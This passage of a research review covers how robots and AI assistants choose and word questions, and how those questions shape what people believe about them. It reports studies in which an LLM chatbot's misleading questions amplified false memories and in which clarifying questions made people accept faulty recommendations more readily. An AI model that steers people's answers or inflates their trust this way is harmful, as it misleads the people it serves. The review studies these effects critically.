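Habibian and colleagues first tested the score on 100 simulated people, who each answered 20 questions from a robot arm or a self-driving car. The robot with the combined score learned as fast as one that maximised information gain, and it kept people as well informed about its learning as one that asked only revealing questions. Asking only revealing questions made the robot learn about as slowly as asking at random, while maximising information gain left people no better informed than random questions did.

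That last result depends heavily on how the simulated people interpreted questions. They used the same formula that the revealing robots optimised, so those robots were bound to do well. Under this formula, a question misleads people whenever its options differ from what the robot has learned, and informative options often must differ from it. Someone who knew that the robot was seeking information could interpret the questions differently.

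Keurulainen, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *The Role of Higher-Order Cognitive Models in Active Learning*, model such a person. In their example, a car-shopping site shows a visitor two prices at a time to find out what they want to spend. The visitor assumes that the site chooses pairs by information gain and looks for the belief b that best explains them:

inferred belief = the b with the largest Σ gain(qᵢ, b)

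When the site's belief strongly favored either a cheap or an expensive car, five pairs were enough to recover a belief that made similar predictions about which questions were informative. When its belief was split between the two groups, 20 pairs revealed the split and roughly where the groups lay, but not the exact belief. The simulated visitor could also notice that the site's belief about them was wrong. They then taught the site by comparing the price it wrongly predicted with the one they wanted, instead of two prices near their preference.

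Informative questions can reveal a great deal in principle, but the evidence here is single computed examples. The calculation also leaves out a normalising term, and this omission favours beliefs that would make almost any question informative. Keurulainen and colleagues did not test this with real people, who would have to do something like the calculation in their heads.

They also point out that a person who expects a robot's questions to seek information can recognise a rhetorical one. A robot that wants information is unlikely to ask a question with an obvious answer, such as "Isn't this how you like it?", so the person infers that the question is meant to tell them something. The dish-stacking robot's late questions might come across this way, or might just seem pointless.

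### Tests with people

Habibian and colleagues ran two online surveys with 50 people each. In the first, people watched sets of three revealing questions from a robot arm and rated, from 1 to 5, how well the robot understood each of three preferences: the arm's height, its distance from a ball, and whether it should finish above a bowl. They correctly identified which preferences the robot was unsure about (p < 0.001), whether there was one or two. The second survey found no significant difference between questions that conveyed everything at once and questions that conveyed one preference at a time. These surveys show that people can tell what a robot is unsure about from revealing questions, but they included no informative or random questions for comparison.

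Two in-person studies of ten people each compared the informative robot with the combined one. In the first, people taught a Fetch robot three tasks, answering eight questions per task from each version. They rated the combined robot's questions easier to answer, more revealing and better focused (p < 0.01 for each). Their ratings of what the two versions finally learned did not differ significantly, but ten people are too few to show that the versions learned equally well. The analysis appears to count several ratings from each person as independent, so the p-values overstate the evidence.

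The second study asked whether people could use what the questions revealed. In a sorting task, the experimenters secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve questions from the combined robot, people recognised that it had not learned the cup but had learned the shelf and the position on it. After twelve from the informative robot, they were undecided about all three. In a stacking task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready:

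| Robot | Questions before the robot was ready | Questions before people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | about 2 to 4 | 12 (the maximum) |
| Combined | about 2 to 4 | about 6 |

The most practical argument for revealing questions is that they help people tell when to stop the robot. Choosing questions by information gain reduces the number asked only if someone stops the robot in time, and people who could not tell that it had finished kept answering. A robot that applied a good stopping rule itself, or announced that it was ready, might have avoided as many unnecessary questions. Habibian and colleagues acknowledge that speech and other displays could also convey what a robot has learned, but they did not compare these with questions.

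The real people evidently did not work out the informative robot's belief the way the simulated car shopper did. No study with people included random questions, so it is unknown whether they learned any more from the robot's questions than they would have from random ones.

### Speaking to lower the person's entropy

A robot can also tell the person things directly. Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018), in *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains*, study a robot that searches a disaster site for an operator who cannot see it. Here the robot tries to lower the entropy of the *person's* belief, and the belief is about the site instead of about the robot. The operator wants to hear about victims but not about every pile of rubble, so the entropy has weights:

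weighted entropy = Σ w(s) × p(s) × ln(1/p(s))

A large weight w(s) means the person cares about possibility s. In one example, the person thinks an object is equally likely to be any of four types, which have weights of 10, 5, 1 and 1.

| Message | Ordinary entropy removed (nats) | Weighted entropy removed |
|---|---|---|
| "It isn't type 3" | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| "It isn't type 1" | 0.29 | 3.33 |
| "It's type 2" | 1.39 | 5.89 |

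The first two messages are equally informative by the ordinary measure, but only the second is worth the person's attention. The weights partly address the objection that entropy treats all differences alike. They follow DeGroot's advice to choose a measure of uncertainty based on what the knowledge is for.

The score for a message is a function of the weighted entropy it removes, and the function's shape determines how often the robot speaks. Suppose the robot finds that the object isn't type 1 and then that it is type 2. If the score is the logarithm of the reduction, two separate messages score 2.14 in total, while waiting and sending only the second scores 1.77. If the score is the square, two messages score 17.6 and one scores 34.7, so the robot waits. In simulations on a small grid with one object, robots sent 0.39 messages per step with the logarithm and 0.25 with the square. A robot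 could also learn the weights and the function from the scores it received, and it adapted when the weights changed, though all the people in these tests were simulated.

The robot always puts its own task first and uses messages only to break ties between equally good plans. This makes sense when the task is a rescue, but it means the robot will not take even a slightly slower route to keep the person informed.

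Low entropy does not make the person's belief correct, since a false statement could lower it as much as a true one. Chitnis and colleagues guard against exaggeration by making the robot send its own probability with each statement, which the person then updates to match. But if the robot is wrong, the person becomes wrong too, and the score is still high. The dish-stacking robot's score is safer here because it rewards the probability that the person gives to the robot's actual state of learning.

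Chitnis and colleagues also assume that the robot knows the person's initial belief and that only the robot's messages change that belief. A robot that also asks questions would break this assumption, since people in Habibian and colleagues' first online survey drew conclusions from questions alone.

### Label, demonstration and feature questions

The form of a question also affects what people think of the robot. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compares three forms. In a *label question*, the robot performs a motion and asks whether it was right. In a *demonstration question*, it sets up a situation and asks the person to show it what to do. In a *feature question*, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether the angle of a bottle matters.

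In a first study of what people ask, twelve people watched videos of four tasks, such as stacking coloured circles into a "sandwich", and could ask questions before and during their own attempts. They asked about 41 questions each. Of these, 82 percent were feature questions, 14 percent label questions and 4 percent demonstration questions. About four in five were yes-or-no questions. People used objects or gestures with 62 percent of their questions, for example holding a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered.

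In the second experiment, 18 people taught Simon, the robot from Cakmak's earlier study, to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink. In each task, Simon asked two questions of the same form.

| Form | Example | Ranked smartest | Ranked easiest to answer | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 3 people | 10 people | 14.1 | 3.3 |
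| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 2 people | 3 people | 7.4 | 24.1 |
| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 13 people | 5 people | 9.6 | 7.2 |

The ranking for smartness was statistically significant, but the ranking for ease was not. Feature questions took longer to answer than label questions, mainly because some people did not understand them at first. Without those cases, the average time for feature questions fell to 4.1 seconds. Each form of question was always used with the same task, so part of any difference may come from the task.

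One person explained their ranking by saying the feature questions showed that Simon understood the task's constraints "at a high level". But the experimenters had written all the questions in advance, and Simon had learned nothing from the demonstrations that could have prompted them. People can therefore overestimate a robot's understanding when its question is well formed, or underestimate it when the question is informative.

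The scripting also prevented the experiment from comparing how much a robot would learn from each form. Quick answers sometimes left out important information. One person answered "yes" to a question about pouring cereal, then explained in the survey that it would work only with a full box. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that robots should be able to interpret answers such as "sometimes".

### Leading questions

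People in the first experiment sometimes added "right?" to a question when they strongly expected a "yes", as in "I turn it clockwise, right?" Cakmak and Thomaz propose that robots could do the same to show what they expect and how confident they are. This would be an easy way to reveal a belief, but telling people the expected answer may change the answer they give.

Suppose mugs A and B are equally likely, and people answer a neutral question wrongly 10 percent of the time. A leading version makes people who want A even more likely to agree, but some people who want B go along with it too:

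| Wording | "Yes" if they want A | "Yes" if they want B | Gain (bits) | Belief in A after "yes" | Belief in B after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it A?" | 90% | 10% | 0.53 | 90% | 90% |
| "It's A, right?" | 98% | 30% | 0.43 | 77% | 97% |

A robot that uses the neutral question's error rate for the leading question will give too much weight to a "yes" and too little to a "no". In the observation model p(y | θ, q), q therefore has to stand for the question's exact wording, including any "right?", and not only its topic. The robot can then compare two wordings as it would two different questions. If the wording changes what people want as well as what they say, the robot is changing θ, and a better observation model will not prevent that.

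Eyewitness studies offer some evidence of how much a machine's wording can sway people, though their questions were designed to mislead. In *Eyewitnesses Are Misled by Human but Not Robot Interviewers*, Bethel, Eakin and colleagues (2013) showed 101 people slides of a crime, then had either a human or a small NAO robot interview them. Misleading information from the human significantly impaired their memory, but the same information from the robot did not. A news report, *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track*, adds that a hidden person controlled the robot and that the human's misleading questions lowered recall accuracy by 40 percent.

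Relying on this result now would be risky. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), misleading questions from a chatbot built on a language model produced false memories in 36.4 percent of responses, compared with 26.8 percent for a scripted chatbot and 21.6 percent for a written survey. When people expressed doubt, the chatbot's replies could reinforce the false detail. A robot that converses fluently may therefore influence people's answers more than the NAO robot did.

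Designers can also word questions so that people's answers better fit the robot's model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the question that people answered when comparing two stretches of behaviour. One version encouraged them to judge the reward collected along the way, and another encouraged them to judge how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. When the wording matched the model used to learn from the answers, the learned behaviour was near-optimal more often than with a neutral question. Such wording could make the observation model more accurate without changing its formula, as long as it changes how people express their preferences and not the preferences themselves.

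A question can produce wrong answers even when it isn't leading. Kruijff and Brenner (2009), in *Phrasing Questions*, describe a robot that realised it might have mistaken a gap between a bin and a table for a doorway. It had already moved on when it asked, "Is there a door here?" People often said "yes", because the room did have a door. Kruijff and Brenner propose that a question should make clear which of the robot's beliefs it concerns and what kind of answer would settle it. Their method leaves out what the robot and the person already share and states the rest, so this robot would have named the bin and the table.

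People also respond to what they think the asker needs. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025) describes a model in which the listener assumes that the speaker chose the most useful question for some decision, then works out which decision that was. If a robot asks "Is the blue mug clean?", a helpful person might reply, "No, but the red one is." That reply contains more than the "yes" or "no" that the robot's observation model allows for. A question chosen to split probabilities evenly, such as "Is it A or D?", may make it harder for the person to guess what the robot needs.

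### What a question seems to promise

Asking for clarification usually implies that the robot is willing to act on the answer. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes a robot that receives an immoral command about "the student" when there are two students. If the robot asks which student, it seems willing to harm one of them, even if it would refuse once it had the answer. After watching such exchanges, people believed more strongly that the robot would consider the act permissible, and they judged the act more permissible themselves.

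A robot that chooses questions by referent entropy would ask which student the person means, because two equally likely students give one bit of uncertainty. A robot that uses action entropy or the value of information would not ask, as long as its model includes its refusal, because it will refuse whichever student the person means and the answer cannot change what it does. The robot therefore has to consider whether the command is acceptable before it tries to resolve the ambiguity.

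A question can also suggest that the assistant has dealt with the topic it asked about. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested this with 180 people who used a text assistant for everyday decisions. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half answered none. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one scenario, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install a smart lock themselves and follow that preference, but recommend a lock that would arrive after the deadline.

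| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing a recommendation (seconds) | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Acceptance rose by about the same amount for correct and faulty recommendations, so the questions made people more accepting without making them better at telling the two apart. General trust in the assistant did not change significantly, so people seem to have concluded only that it had understood this task.

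The effect was strongest for the topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted 72 percent of faulty paragraphs on those topics, compared with 59 percent on topics it had not asked about. They also pointed out the fault less often, in 23 percent of cases instead of 37. Paragraphs on the topics it had asked about followed the person's own answers, while the others followed a randomly chosen preference, so part of the difference may come from the better fit rather than from being asked. The decisions had no real consequences, and people might check more carefully before spending their own money.

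These people overestimated the assistant, whereas those who taught the informative robot arm underestimated it. A designer who measures only whether questions increase confidence would count the overestimate as a success. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants run extra checks on the parts of an answer they have asked about, since people are least likely to catch mistakes there.
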